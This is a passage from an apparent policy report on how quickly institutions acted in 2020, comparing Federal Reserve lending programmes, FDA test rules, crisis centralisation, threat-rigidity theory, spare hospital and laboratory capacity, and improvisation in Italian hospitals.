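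On 9 March 2020 share prices fell so steeply that American exchanges halted trading for the first time since 1997. Over the next few days companies struggled to borrow short-term, and investors pulled money out of funds that lend to them. The Federal Reserve announced its first section 13(3) programmes on 17 March, eight days after the halt and 27 days after the share market's peak on 19 February. By then it had already cut interest rates twice and begun buying government bonds under its ordinary powers.

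Three of the programmes closely followed designs from 2008. The last column of the table shows how many days the original programmes took to go from announcement to first lending.

| What the programme supported | Announced (2020) | First lending or purchase | Days | Days in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities dealers | 17 March | 20 March | 3 | 1 |
| Money market funds | 18 March | 23 March | 5 | 3 |
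| Short-term company debt | 17 March | 14 April | 28 | 20 |
| Company bonds already on the market | 23 March | 12 May | 50 | No equivalent |
| States and cities | 9 April | 5 June | 57 | No equivalent |

Once announced, the reused programmes started much sooner than the new ones, but each took longer to start than its 2008 original. The old designs seem to have saved time mainly before the announcement, when officials would otherwise have been deciding what to offer. Officials announced the programme for short-term company debt 22 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, and eight days after the trading halt in 2020. This comparison is rough because the two shocks were different.

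The Treasury's approval caused no visible delay in March 2020, because the secretary, Steven Mnuchin, wanted the programmes and approved them as they were announced. But in November he declined to extend several of them beyond the end of the year, although the Federal Reserve publicly said it would prefer to keep them all. An approval step is almost no obstacle when both sides agree, so quick approval in one crisis is a poor guide to how the step will work in the next.

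### How much an announcement can do by itself

Much of the fall in companies' borrowing costs seems to have come from the Federal Reserve's announcement that it would support company bonds. The extra interest that financially sound companies paid compared with the government peaked at about four percentage points on 23 March, the day of the announcement, and had roughly halved by the time of the first purchase on 12 May. The two programmes for company bonds could have bought $750 billion but bought only about $14 billion.

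A promise can work this way because investors in a panic sell partly for fear that others will sell first. If they believe the central bank will buy, they have less reason to hurry. In 2020 they believed this partly because the central bank had a clear legal power, could create the money it lent and had used similar programmes in 2008.

Other measures contributed alongside the announcement. On the same day, the Federal Reserve promised to buy as many government bonds as necessary, and within the week Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion. Money market funds also needed actual loans, and the programme supporting them had lent about $50 billion by early April.

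Health agencies achieve much less than central banks by making an announcement. South Korea's promise of swift approval encouraged companies to start work before any test kit existed, but the agencies could not detect infections until they had working tests. An agency that announces capacity it does not have may also persuade others that they need not act, as the CDC's assurance of 21 February did.

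### Comparing an agency with itself

Three cases from two countries cannot establish a general rule about emergency powers, and the agencies differ in several other ways, any of which could explain some of the gap in speed. South Korea's officials had recent experience of a failed response and Federal Reserve officials could draw on the 2008 financial crisis, while the FDA's earlier emergencies had involved far fewer tests. The Federal Reserve decides most matters independently of the president, whereas the FDA is part of a government department. Lending is also easier to speed up than manufacturing because it mostly requires contracts and staff.

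Comparisons within one agency avoid part of this problem, because an agency's expertise and independence hardly change in a month. The FDA authorised the CDC's kit in a day and then took 25 days to let other laboratories start without prior authorisation. The Federal Reserve took three days to start one programme and 57 to start another under the same section of law. General competence cannot account for differences this large, which depended more on whether the agency had a ready design and an experienced partner, and whether its rules let others begin.

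### Looking for the added step in advance

Officials can look for hidden requirements before a crisis by listing everyone who might help and what each may do the day before and the day after an emergency declaration. They would have seen from such a list that American hospital laboratories would lose their usual freedom when the emergency power came into use. They could then have decided in advance whether the gain in accuracy justified the loss of speed, and for how long.

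The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, made a similar recommendation, that the FDA define when it will refrain from enforcing its rules, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA has also accepted a recommendation from the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton to develop a framework for validating tests, which would address the shortage of samples better than any change in the law. Neither measure would have given the country a second test if the first one failed. To prepare for that, the FDA could have invited several developers to apply in January and published what their tests had to match, as South Korea did. It could also have asked laboratories each week how many patients they could test.

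## Choosing who decides: centralisation and the threat-rigidity theory

In February 2020, testing in the United States depended on one agency's kit, and hospital laboratories needed permission to use their own tests. Crises often centralise decisions like this, leaving them to fewer and more senior people. This can save time because fewer people have to agree, but it loses time if those people are overloaded, badly informed or wrong.

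### How a threat makes an organisation rigid

The best-known theory of why control tightens comes from three management researchers. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argue that a threat affects individuals, groups and organisations in much the same way. As Amabile and Conti (1999) define it, a threat is an outside event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests. The theory has three steps:

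1. People take in less information. They attend to fewer things and rely on fewer channels.
2. Control tightens, as influence passes to fewer people higher up.
3. With less information and fewer voices, the organisation falls back on the response it knows best.

Staw and his co-authors think rigidity can help or harm, depending on how much circumstances have changed. If they have changed only a little, the practised response is probably right, and the organisation reaches it sooner by not debating alternatives. If they have changed radically, past learning no longer applies and rigidity makes the threat worse. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion. But it is hard to know which kind of threat has arrived. COVID-19 looked familiar to most health ministries, and Taiwan's routines from SARS worked well against it, while Britain's influenza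 plan did not.

The less familiar half of the theory predicts that groups unite when they blame a threat on something outside the group and expect to overcome it. When they blame their own failings or expect to lose, cohesion falls, dissent grows and leaders have less influence.

The theory predicts rigidity only once people feel threatened, so it cannot explain Britain's slow response in February 2020, when ministers mostly did not feel threatened. It is more relevant to what governments did from March onwards. The evidence for the theory is also fairly weak. Staw and his co-authors reviewed earlier research instead of running new experiments, and much of the research on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. More than forty years later, in *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode and colleagues (2025) were still asking researchers to clarify which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions.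 Until that is clear, an analyst can use the theory to explain both tightening and loosening of control after the fact.

### When crises do not centralise decisions

Early crisis research mostly studied presidents and their advisers in international confrontations, which made centralisation look almost universal. Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin questioned this in a 1993 article that Boin (2008) reprinted in *Crisis Management*. They looked at a wider range of crises and found seven patterns other than centralisation.

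In some crises, authority moves downwards. After an explosion on the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, flight managers on the ground still hoped for a lunar landing, but the astronauts had felt the jolt and understood the damage better. Ground control gradually gave the crew a larger part in bringing the ship home. Governments can also plan such a shift, as American presidents did when they authorised some commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if an enemy had destroyed Washington. Sometimes people at the scene act before they can consult anyone.

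In the other four patterns, nobody is clearly in charge. Agencies bargain with one another, leaders choose not to make a decision, officials freeze under pressure, or each body insists that the crisis is another's job. A crisis centre may then formally exist but be little more than a meeting place for rivals.

Authority can also shift downwards when the centre is overloaded. In December 1975 young South Moluccans hijacked a train at Wijster in the Netherlands. Two days later, after the hijackers had killed two hostages, sympathisers seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. Official plans called for a national response to terrorism under judicial authorities, but the ministers' crisis centre was now dealing with two sieges. The mayor of Amsterdam therefore took a prominent role in handling the consulate siege. He was a former justice minister with a background in the Dutch East Indies,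 which made the change much easier than it would have been with most mayors. A plan that depends on one centre should name in advance who will handle a second emergency.

't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin suggest that three things shape the response to a crisis. The first is how much time people think they have, because they improvise and bypass procedures when it seems very short. The second is where they work. Staff at the scene feel the pressure directly, while senior officials also worry about longer-term consequences. The third is the organisation's structure before the crisis. Strict hierarchies adapt less easily than organisations already used to working in project teams.

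The Heysel stadium disaster in Brussels in 1985 shows how a strict hierarchy can hinder a crisis response. Belgian police officers in the stands watched trouble between rival football supporters escalate for about 25 minutes. Their instructions were vague, they could not reach their commander, and the chain of command did not let them contact anyone above him. The crowd panic that followed killed 39 people.

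### What 13 democracies did in 2020

Researchers could track centralisation month by month during COVID-19. Kleider and Toubeau (2024), in *Evaluating Territorial Authority over Policy Responses to the Crisis*, scored who held authority over closures, gatherings and movement in 13 democracies from January to December 2020. A country scored 0 if its regions could neither tighten nor loosen national rules, and 3 if its regions could close schools, businesses and transport, ban events and order people to stay at home. A separate scale from 0 to 2 measured whether national and regional leaders shared decisions. A country scored 2 if these leaders met regularly and their meetings could bind everyone present.

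Eight of the 13 countries moved authority to the national government in the first wave. Five of these (Austria, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Switzerland) gave some of it back in the summer. Austria, Belgium and Italy centralised again in the autumn, but less than before. Australia, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States left their regions' powers unchanged throughout.

The rise and fall fits the second step of the threat-rigidity theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that governments wanted quick national decisions when cases were rising. Kleider and Toubeau suggest that the autumn shift was smaller because the crisis had become more of a routine emergency. By autumn many people also blamed their governments as well as the virus. Under the second half of the theory, this may be another reason for the smaller shift, because it would have made it harder for leaders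 to centralise power again.

The scores cover only formal powers, so they cannot show whether leaders took in less information or stuck to old routines. They can also misrepresent who was making the decisions. The United Kingdom has the highest score for regional authority, but the governments in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast relied heavily on London in February, and two of the three lacked lockdown powers until 25 March. France had the most centralised arrangement from 14 February, but its lockdown began 32 days later. Comparisons across more countries do show a statistical link between centralisation and speed, but the French case shows that a government can centralise authority without using it promptly.

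### Did managers under threat become more rigid?

Two surveys test the theory inside organisations. Between December 2020 and April 2021, Barbera, Dom and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from local government managers*, surveyed 590 managers in French, German, Italian and British municipalities with more than 15,000 inhabitants. They asked how threatening the managers found the crisis, how much their municipality had cut or ended services, and how much it had changed the way it worked.

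Managers who felt more threatened reported both more cuts and more adaptation. If threat simply made organisations rigid, they should have reported more cuts but less adaptation. The differences were small: a manager whose sense of threat was one standard deviation higher reported 0.17 standard deviations more cutting and 0.19 more adaptation, or about 0.16 and 0.13 of a point on a five-point scale. Barbera and colleagues had expected both increases, because people who face losses sometimes take more risks to avoid them.

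The survey is limited evidence on rigidity. National rules obliged many municipalities to close services, so a cut in services need not reflect a rigid manager. The managers also answered every question at the same time, so the survey cannot show whether feeling threatened led them to adapt or adapting made the crisis feel more threatening. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that threat generally stops public bodies from changing. Managers who said their organisation encouraged people to challenge assumptions also reported fewer cuts.

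The other survey, *Do public frontline managers involve frontline professionals in managerial decision-making* (2024), tested whether managers under pressure listened to fewer people. It covered 169 physicians in 143 Danish hospital departments. In early 2021 the physicians recalled how much their clinical director had involved staff in decisions before the pandemic and during its first month. They also rated how heavily their department had been involved in handling COVID-19. Comparing each physician's answers for the two periods removed the effect of fixed differences between departments, such as their size or speciality.

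Staff involvement in operational decisions, meaning how to solve day-to-day problems, changed more favourably in the departments most affected, with a gap of nine percentage points between an untouched department and the hardest-hit one. Involvement in strategic decisions about goals and priorities showed no such straight-line relationship. A further analysis suggested that directors may have involved staff least in strategy where the crisis was moderately severe.

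Physicians' average involvement in operational decisions hardly changed, from 2.91 to 2.87 on a five-point scale, so the nine-point gap does not reflect a general rise in consultation. The average and the gap together imply that physicians in untouched departments lost about a quarter of a point of influence, while those in the hardest-hit departments gained about a tenth. Perhaps directors of quieter departments mostly passed on national orders to postpone treatment. Directors in intensive care had to prepare three times their normal capacity within 8 to 10 days, and one of them admitted that "we did not really know the job".

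The physicians were recalling events from a year earlier, and about 40 per cent were union representatives or their deputies, so the sample may not be typical. The study is useful mainly because it separates who has the authority to decide from how many people the decider consults, which the word "centralisation" tends to merge. The clinical directors kept their authority throughout, but those under most pressure still drew on their staff. In terms of threat-rigidity theory, control can tighten without the flow of information narrowing.

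### A quick first decision and a quick correction

Centralisation can speed up the first decision but slow the correction of a mistake. Suppose a national government can choose a measure in 3 days but needs another 21 to discover and fix a wrong choice. Regional governments need 10 days to agree on a measure, but they can fix a wrong one in 7 because they are closer to the results. If the first choice is wrong with probability w, the expected wait for a workable measure is 3 + 21w days under the national government and 10 + 7w days under the regional governments.

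The two times are equal when w, the chance of error, is one half. With a familiar threat and a 10 per cent chance of error, the national government takes about 5 days and the regions about 11. With a new threat and an 80 per cent chance of error, the national government takes about 20 days and the regions about 16. This matches Staw and colleagues' distinction between small and radical change. The figures are invented, and they understate the benefit of a quick start if even a flawed measure would slow the spread. But they show why speed on the first day is a poor test of an arrangement's performance over a month.

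Most of the delay in correcting a wrong central decision is probably the time it takes to discover the error. The FDA took 17 days after authorising the CDC's test to ask how many laboratories were using it, but it changed its national policy 8 days after getting the answer. Denmark's government closed schools long before it had a full economic assessment, yet it began reopening primary schools in mid-April, earlier than most of Europe. A central body can therefore reverse a decision quickly if it receives the evidence and is willing to consider it.

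### Against centralising by reflex

Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers (2024), in *The politics of crisis management in the Netherlands*, criticise what they call the "centralization reflex", the assumption that leaders manage a crisis better with more power at the top. They describe how Dutch crisis management became more centralised after successive shocks. After a fireworks explosion in 2000 and a fatal bar fire soon after, the government pooled local emergency services in 25 "safety regions", each led in a crisis by the mayor of its largest city. After the 11 September attacks and two political murders, it created a national counterterrorism coordinator, whose remit soon grew to include public order and other security matters.

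They object mainly on democratic grounds, because a government that gains power whenever people perceive a crisis has a reason to call more things crises. They found that newspapers used the word "crisis" together with "policy" more often from 2006 onwards, without a matching rise in disasters. They concede that they cannot prove this caused the growth of executive power, and that it is hard to say whether centralisation has improved or worsened Dutch crisis management. They still think many types of crisis call for local or regional powers.

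That advice suits a flood or a factory fire better than a pandemic, because a region that leaves its bars open can infect its neighbours. Each region bears the full burden of its own restrictions but shares the benefit with the others, so each has a reason to do too little. In the United States, state governors held most of the authority, and no regular meeting with the federal government settled a common policy. People travelled to states with looser rules and started new outbreaks. Governors formed three regional pacts in April 2020, well after the first wave had begun, and none was legally binding. Canada's premiers also resisted central control, though with less hostility, and rejected the use of the federal Emergencies Act in the same month. Kleider and Toubeau suspect that rivalry between parties helps explain why coordination failed, but two countries are too few to establish this.

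Australia reached common decisions without taking powers from its states. On 13 March 2020 it created a National Cabinet of the prime minister and the heads of the states and territories, which met almost daily and decided by consensus. Kleider and Toubeau score its decisions as binding, although the states carried them out under their own laws. They conclude that Australia and Germany coordinated about as effectively as countries that centralised. They base this conclusion on other researchers' case studies, since their own scores do not measure infections or deaths. Australia also had other advantages as an island that could close its borders.

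Coordination by consensus also takes time and can become less effective over time. German states complied less reliably later in the pandemic. In April 2021 the federal parliament wrote its own infection thresholds into law, partly because some states were not applying a rule they had agreed with the chancellor in March.

### Three ways to assign authority, and signs of rigidity

| Arrangement | When it suits | Main danger | Example |
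|---|---|---|---|
| Decide centrally | The threat is familiar and crosses regional borders | One mistake affects everyone, and the centre hears of it late | Switzerland, 16 March to mid-June 2020 |
| Delegate with limits | Conditions vary, but every region needs a minimum of protection | The minimum itself may be wrong | Austria in spring 2020, where states could tighten some national rules but not loosen them |
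| Let local bodies act unless stopped | The threat is new and local staff know most about it | Regions undercut one another, and poor work goes unchecked | American laboratories after 29 February 2020 |

An institution can move between these arrangements if its rules specify when. Switzerland's 2012 Epidemics Act sets three levels. Normally the cantons decide for themselves, in a "special" situation the federal government may decide after consulting them, and in an "extraordinary" situation it may decide alone. Authority moved to the federal government in March 2020 and partly back to the cantons in June without a new law.

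The Swiss design's one doubtful feature is that the federal government's duty to consult the cantons disappears in the most serious situations, when the government most needs to know what they are seeing. A better rule might let it act first but require it to hear from them within two or three days. *Reexamining threat rigidity*, a 2009 conference paper, recommends borrowing from crew resource management, the aviation training that teaches junior crew to speak up and captains to listen, and from organisations that run dangerous technology safely, both of which leave the leader in charge.

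Rigidity is hard to see from the inside because a group under threat tends to experience it as unity and firm leadership. Outsiders can see some of the signs: meetings shrink to people who already agree, urgent requests wait for one person's signature or local staff start breaking rules to get anything done, and officials answer new evidence by repeating the plan. Reviewers can also ask which early decisions the centre has changed and who prompted each change. If it has changed none after a month of facing a new threat, bad news is probably not reaching it.

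## Keeping spare capacity: what slack does for speed and what it costs

Once leaders have decided, other people have to carry out the decision, and in early 2020 many of them were already fully occupied. In 1963, the organisation theorists Richard Cyert and James March introduced the idea of slack, or resources beyond what normal work needs. They observed that firms usually pay staff, owners and suppliers somewhat more than is needed to keep them, and that this excess cushions the firm when business turns bad.

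Later researchers distinguished free slack from absorbed slack. Free slack includes cash in reserve, an empty ward or an employee with no fixed assignment. A manager can redirect it the same day. Absorbed slack is spread through routine work, for example in appointments that run longer than necessary or tasks that could wait a month. To use it, a manager first has to interrupt or scale back other work.

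In *Building Resilience in Public Organizations*, Van de Walle (2014) argues that public bodies need some of the spare capacity that auditors call waste. Reformers usually treat duplicate units and idle skills as potential savings, whereas engineers deliberately build structures stronger than the expected load requires. A public body that keeps only what its present tasks need may run very efficiently, but it has fewer ways to respond when those tasks change. Van de Walle concedes that standard procedures also help organisations react quickly to shocks.

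The argument is conceptual, with no data. It also gives a budget-holder little help in choosing which waste to keep, because anything that turned out to be useful looks prudent in hindsight. Queueing theory is more specific about how much spare capacity a service needs.

### Why the last few per cent cost so much time

Suppose one clerk handles cases in order of arrival and is busy for a share u of the time. When a new case arrives, there are on average u/(1 − u) cases ahead of it, including the one the clerk is working on. Each takes the same time on average, so the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average handling time. If the clerk is busy 80 per cent of the time, the average wait is 0.8/0.2, or 4, times the average handling time. At 95 per cent, it is 19 times.

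The formula assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average, that service times vary widely, that nobody leaves the queue before being served and that the queue has had time to settle. It also assumes a single server, which makes it a poor guide to waits in a hospital with hundreds of beds. People wait far less when ten clerks share one queue, as the table shows, but the wait still rises steeply as the clerks get busier.

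| Share of capacity in normal use | Average wait, one clerk (service times) | Average wait, ten clerks sharing a queue | Days to clear the backlog after a two-week surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.2 | 14 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.7 | 49 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.7 | 119 |

The last column shows why a surge is worse than the formula suggests. The formula works only while fewer cases arrive than the service can handle. Suppose an office can handle 100 cases a day and arrivals rise by half for two weeks. If it normally receives 80 cases a day, it now receives 120 and builds up a backlog of 280, which it can clear at 20 a day once arrivals return to normal. If it normally receives 95, the backlog reaches 595 and the office can clear only five a day.

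A crisis may also reduce capacity. If a tenth of the staff fall ill, the office that was running at 80 per cent of capacity rises to 89 per cent, and the one that was at 95 per cent can no longer keep up even with its ordinary work.

Slack helps least against a threat that keeps growing. Suppose an epidemic at first adds one case a day to the office's work, and the number doubles every three days. With room for five extra cases a day, the office reaches its limit in about seven days. With room for twenty, it takes about thirteen, so four times as much slack gains only six days. No affordable amount of slack can absorb an epidemic that nobody slows, but it can give an institution time to expand.

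### How English hospitals found room in 2020

English hospitals entered the pandemic with little spare capacity. Bed occupancy averaged 90.2 per cent in 2019/20 and often exceeded 95 per cent in winter, according to the King's Fund's *NHS hospital bed numbers*. The think tank IPPR found only about 700 open and unoccupied intensive care beds in all of England at the end of 2019, Ekklesia reported.

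In March 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Module 3 Report* on the health services. In a statement on the report, the inquiry's chair, Hallett, summarised the result as "we coped, but only just". Some hospitals nearly ran out of oxygen and diverted patients elsewhere. Recruitment drives did not produce enough critical care staff, so at the end of March 2020 the health service relaxed its staffing ratios, allowing one intensive care nurse to look after up to four patients instead of the usual one. The BBC reported that some were looking after five or six.

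Bed counts for the same spring look much less alarming. Mateen, Wilde and colleagues (2021), in *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England*, used the daily returns that hospitals sent to the National Health Service (NHS) from 27 March to 5 June. Hospitals increased the number of beds suitable for ventilated patients by more than half. National occupancy never exceeded 62 per cent for these beds or 72 per cent for ordinary beds.

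The two accounts are compatible. The returns counted a bed only if it had staff, but presumably a bed still counted when its nurse was also looking after three other patients. Hospitals had also made room by postponing non-urgent operations and discharging patients sooner, and some people who needed care probably stayed away. At the lowest point, patients without COVID-19 occupied about 53,000 fewer beds than in the first three months of the year, a fall of 59 per cent.

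Some of this was necessary care rather than absorbed slack. Millions of people across the UK had operations cancelled, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland paused cancer screening, which led to late diagnoses and deaths. A good test of whether a resource is slack is whether anybody suffers when a manager takes it away. By that test, English hospitals had less slack than the number of beds they freed.

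The room they did find was unevenly spread. Of 125 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, 23 filled all their ventilator beds at some point, for a combined 81 days. On all but five of those days, another trust in the same local partnership had room. The table's third column shows the same problem, with ten clerks losing most of the benefit of their number because each has a separate queue. Haywood reports that moving critically ill patients to wherever there was capacity worked across the rich countries of the OECD, though it needed better information than many health services had at the start.

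The NHS also built space that it could not staff. Seven temporary Nightingale hospitals had a theoretical capacity of 9,150 beds, but no more than 113 were in use at the peak. The BBC attributes this mainly to a shortage of staff, while Mateen and colleagues suggest that spare beds in ordinary hospitals were part of the reason. The Queen Elizabeth Hospital in Birmingham, a permanent hospital, had space for 100 intensive care beds but funding for only 67, one of its senior doctors told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

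### Laboratories and contact tracers

A lack of capacity slowed the response more directly in testing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), as described in Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, found that the UK had a reliable test in January 2020 but lacked coordinated laboratory capacity. By March, the UK had temporarily stopped widespread community testing, and policymakers then had little information on how fast the virus was spreading.

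The first of the large new "Lighthouse" laboratories opened on 9 April, 17 days after the prime minister announced the lockdown. Evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry shows that testing was constrained by a worldwide shortage of reagents, the chemicals that the tests use, as well as by laboratory space. An extra laboratory would have added little capacity without reagents to run the tests.

Contact tracing took longer still. Dido Harding told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the prime minister phoned her on 5 May to ask her to lead a rapid expansion of testing and tracing. The new service, NHS Test and Trace, started on 28 May, 66 days after the lockdown announcement. A small reserve of trained staff could not have traced every contact in March, but it would have given the service a team to expand.

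South Korea's government also had little spare laboratory capacity of its own. Its advantage was being able to quickly add the capacity of private laboratories it had accredited in advance.

### How good is the evidence that slack saves time?

These cases support the link between slack and speed but don't measure it. The closest they come is South Korea, which brought private laboratories into testing faster for COVID-19 than for Zika. But its disease control agency had also gained experience between the two outbreaks, so we cannot attribute all of the improvement to standby capacity.

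Larger comparisons often measure something other than speed. The Health Foundation's *Did hospital capacity affect mortality during the pandemic’s first wave?* compares countries' staff and beds with their deaths. Deaths depend on a population's age and health and on when the virus arrived, as well as on how quickly anyone acted. Beds are also a doubtful measure of slack in a study of speed, because they help a country treat patients but do almost nothing to help it detect an outbreak or issue an order.

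### Slack is expensive, easy to cut and may invite delay

An agency that runs at 80 per cent of capacity instead of 95 needs about 19 per cent more capacity to do the same work. If a crisis comes once in twenty years, the agency will spend nearly four annual budgets on spare capacity for each crisis. This overstates the cost, because the spare capacity also shortens waits in ordinary years. Even so, few finance ministries would agree to fund it for every agency.

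Institutions also tend to cut slack in quiet years, when the savings are visible at once but the harm is not. The Health Foundation's *REAL Centre Projections* (2021) show that the number of hospital beds in England fell by 5 per cent between 2010/11 and 2018/19 while admissions rose by 15 per cent, so each bed served about a fifth more admissions. Shorter stays can make that possible, and they make a hospital more efficient by any ordinary measure, but they also leave it with fewer patients it can safely send home in an emergency.

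A less obvious objection to spare capacity is that it gives leaders a reason to wait. Many governments watched intensive care numbers in 2020. If a government locks down only when its intensive care beds are nearly full, and the epidemic doubles every three days, then doubling the beds delays the lockdown by three days, by which time the epidemic is twice as large. The UK's experience is a reason not to make too much of this, because it had very little spare hospital capacity for a rich country and was still slower to impose restrictions than Germany, Sweden or the Netherlands.

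The objection that slack makes waiting look safer applies mainly to spare treatment capacity. Spare laboratories and contact tracers find cases sooner, which strengthens the argument for acting. An institution that wants to respond quickly is probably better off spending a given sum on detecting a threat than on absorbing it.

### Cheaper substitutes

An institution can avoid paying for idle capacity by arranging to obtain it quickly.

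| Substitute | Cost in a quiet year | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve contract with a supplier | A retainer | The supplier has promised the same capacity to other customers |
| Staff on call | Retainers and refresher training | People have moved on, fallen ill or lost the skill |
| Cross-training of existing staff | Training days | Their usual work stops |
| Standing fund | Money that the body cannot spend on anything else | There is nothing to buy |

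England's contract with private hospitals shows how expensive such an arrangement can be when made late. In March 2020 the NHS agreed to pay £235 million for 14 weeks. Its patients used about 57,000 bed-days between 2 April and 5 June, at roughly £2,700 each if the fee is spread evenly over the 14 weeks. The contract also covered operating theatres, so the price of the beds alone was lower. At the peak, patients without COVID-19 filled less than a fifth of the beds, and COVID-19 patients never filled more than 134. A contract negotiated before the crisis could have set a small standing fee and a price for each use.

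Cross-training is probably cheaper, because the agency already employs the people and pays only for their training days. It works best when their usual work can safely wait. When hospitals moved staff into intensive care in 2020, the wards those staff left had fewer people.

On-call staff are harder to rely on in a crisis that affects everyone. The health service invited retired staff to return in 2020 but still did not have enough critical care staff. An agency that keeps in touch with former employees and tests their skills each year would presumably do better than one that appeals to them in an emergency.

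Of the four kinds of slack, a standing fund is the fastest to release and the easiest to misjudge. The Federal Reserve could act quickly because its borrowers lacked money. But money could not have produced more trained intensive care nurses in April 2020, and spending more on reagents might only have raised their price. A fund is therefore more useful alongside the other three kinds than in place of them.

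### Setting the amount, the kind and the release rule

A budget-holder can estimate how much slack an agency needs from how long the agency takes to expand. Suppose the work created by a new threat takes up 1 per cent of the agency's capacity at first and doubles every three days. If the agency needs 12 days to bring in more people, the work will by then take up 16 per cent of its capacity, so it must keep that much slack. If it needs 15 days, it must keep 32 per cent. Getting a contract signed or a security check finished three days sooner would help as much as doubling the reserve, and would nearly always be cheaper.

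Institutions should keep slack in whatever takes longest to obtain. That is usually skilled people, who can take years to train, whereas a government can rent office space or release cash within days. For hospitals, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary* similarly calls for plans that show how beds, space, equipment and staffing can all expand. The full recommendations, in the Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems*, would also require hospitals to keep an up-to-date record of their power, ventilation and oxygen systems, and governments to publish the expansion plans, test them and review them every three years.

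These requirements are sensible, but a plan to redeploy nurses is limited by how many nurses there are. In 2020 hospitals relied on their employees' goodwill to cover much of the shortfall. Weightmans' *The Module 3 report of the UK Covid -19 Inquiry* quotes a warning from the full report that next time there may be no workforce "able or willing" to work in such conditions.

Somebody must also have the authority to release the reserve, and a reason to do so. The trusts with empty ventilator beds had reason to keep them in case their own patients needed them. English intensive care units use a scale called CRITCON, which rates the strain on a unit without relying on bed numbers, according to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). A high rating can trigger help from neighbouring hospitals, which postpone routine work and open extra beds. A rule like this takes the decision away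 from the manager who would lose by sharing. Managers could instead release the reserve for every busy week, so the rule should also specify who must refill it and by when.

A shortage of slack is usually visible years before a crisis. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) lists several problems of this kind, including high bed occupancy, unfilled posts and sickness absence. The Nuffield Trust (2026), a health think tank, said that the problems in the report had been "hiding in plain sight". Other public bodies can easily check for equivalent signs. An agency is short of slack if a predictable busy season forces it to cancel work, if it cannot spare anyone for an emergency exercise, or if one person's holiday stops a task. An agency's managers should also be able to name ten people who could start on a new problem tomorrow, and the work that would stop while they did.

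## Improvising with what is at hand

Even an agency with plenty of slack will face needs nobody foresaw, and its staff then have to work out a response while carrying it out. Moorman and Miner (1998), in *Organizational improvisation and organizational memory*, define improvisation by how close together in time people design an action and carry it out. Improvisation is therefore a matter of degree, and an order that officials draft overnight is more improvised than one they draft over a month.

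Bricolage concerns materials, not timing. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss contrasted an engineer, who works out what a job needs and then obtains it, with a bricoleur, a handyman who starts from whatever is in the workshop. *When Is Less More?* (2022) uses a later definition by the management researchers Ted Baker and Reed Nelson: making do by combining the resources at hand to meet new problems and opportunities. People in a hurry often combine bricolage with improvisation because they have no time to order parts, but bricolage can also be planned, as when a team spends months designing a machine made of scrap.

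Trial and error is a series of attempts in which people compare the results, and they may plan each attempt carefully. An improviser may get only one attempt. Suppose a hospital runs short of masks:

| Way of acting | When people design the action | What they use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a plan | Before the crisis | What the plan lists | Managers open the stockpile |
| Trial and error | Before each attempt | Anything they can get | Buyers test three new designs and keep the best |
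| Improvisation | While acting | Anything they can get | Nurses work out how to share masks as the ward fills |
| Bricolage | Before or while acting | What is already at hand | An architects' office prints masks on the machine it uses for models |

### Why improvisers need practice

Karl Weick used jazz as a model for improvisation. Jazz musicians rework phrases and chord sequences they have practised for years. Capano and Toth (2022), in *Thinking outside the box, improvisation, and fast learning*, quote his description of improvisation as a mixture of "the pre-composed and the spontaneous".

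Improvising as a group also requires people to know one another's roles. At Mann Gulch in 1949, as a wildfire closed in on his crew, foreman Wagner Dodge lit a second fire in the grass ahead and lay down in its ashes, where the main fire had nothing left to burn. Dodge survived, but none of the crew joined him when he called. In Weick's account, the crew hardly knew Dodge and had already stopped working as a team, so his idea made no sense to them. Weick's remedy is for each member to be able to picture the whole team's roles and rebuild the team if it breaks up.

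A ship's crew lost its navigation system on the way into a harbour. The sailors called out estimates of their position and each worked out part of the calculation, until they had a routine that got the ship in. *The Convergence of Planning and Execution* (Moorman and Miner, 1998) reports that no one on board understood the whole system they had improvised.

The same article tested improvisation in companies developing new products. The companies improvised more in turbulent markets and less when they had more organisational memory, meaning stored knowledge and routines. Improvisation could make the products less successful, although some conditions weakened or reversed this effect. Developing a product differs from responding to an emergency, but this result is a reason not to assume that improvising helps. The finding about memory fits Weick's theory better than it first appears to, because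 an organisation with many routines may improvise well but seldom need to.

### Three Italian regions

Capano and Toth searched news reports, social media and databases for unplanned responses in Italian health care in early 2020, then chose the cases that best illustrated these responses.

On 20 February Annalisa Malara, an anaesthetist in Codogno, Lombardy, was treating a 38-year-old man whose pneumonia had become critical within hours. National guidance reserved tests for people who had been in China or near a known case, and neither applied to him. Malara asked the local health authority for permission to test him anyway, and it told her she could if she took responsibility. The positive result revealed the outbreak in Lombardy.

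Capano and Toth distinguish this from improvisation, because Malara rejected a rule instead of filling a gap in one. Her decision was sound even before the result came back, because an unnecessary swab would have cost very little, while a missed outbreak could kill thousands of people. Most rules are riskier to break than this one was.

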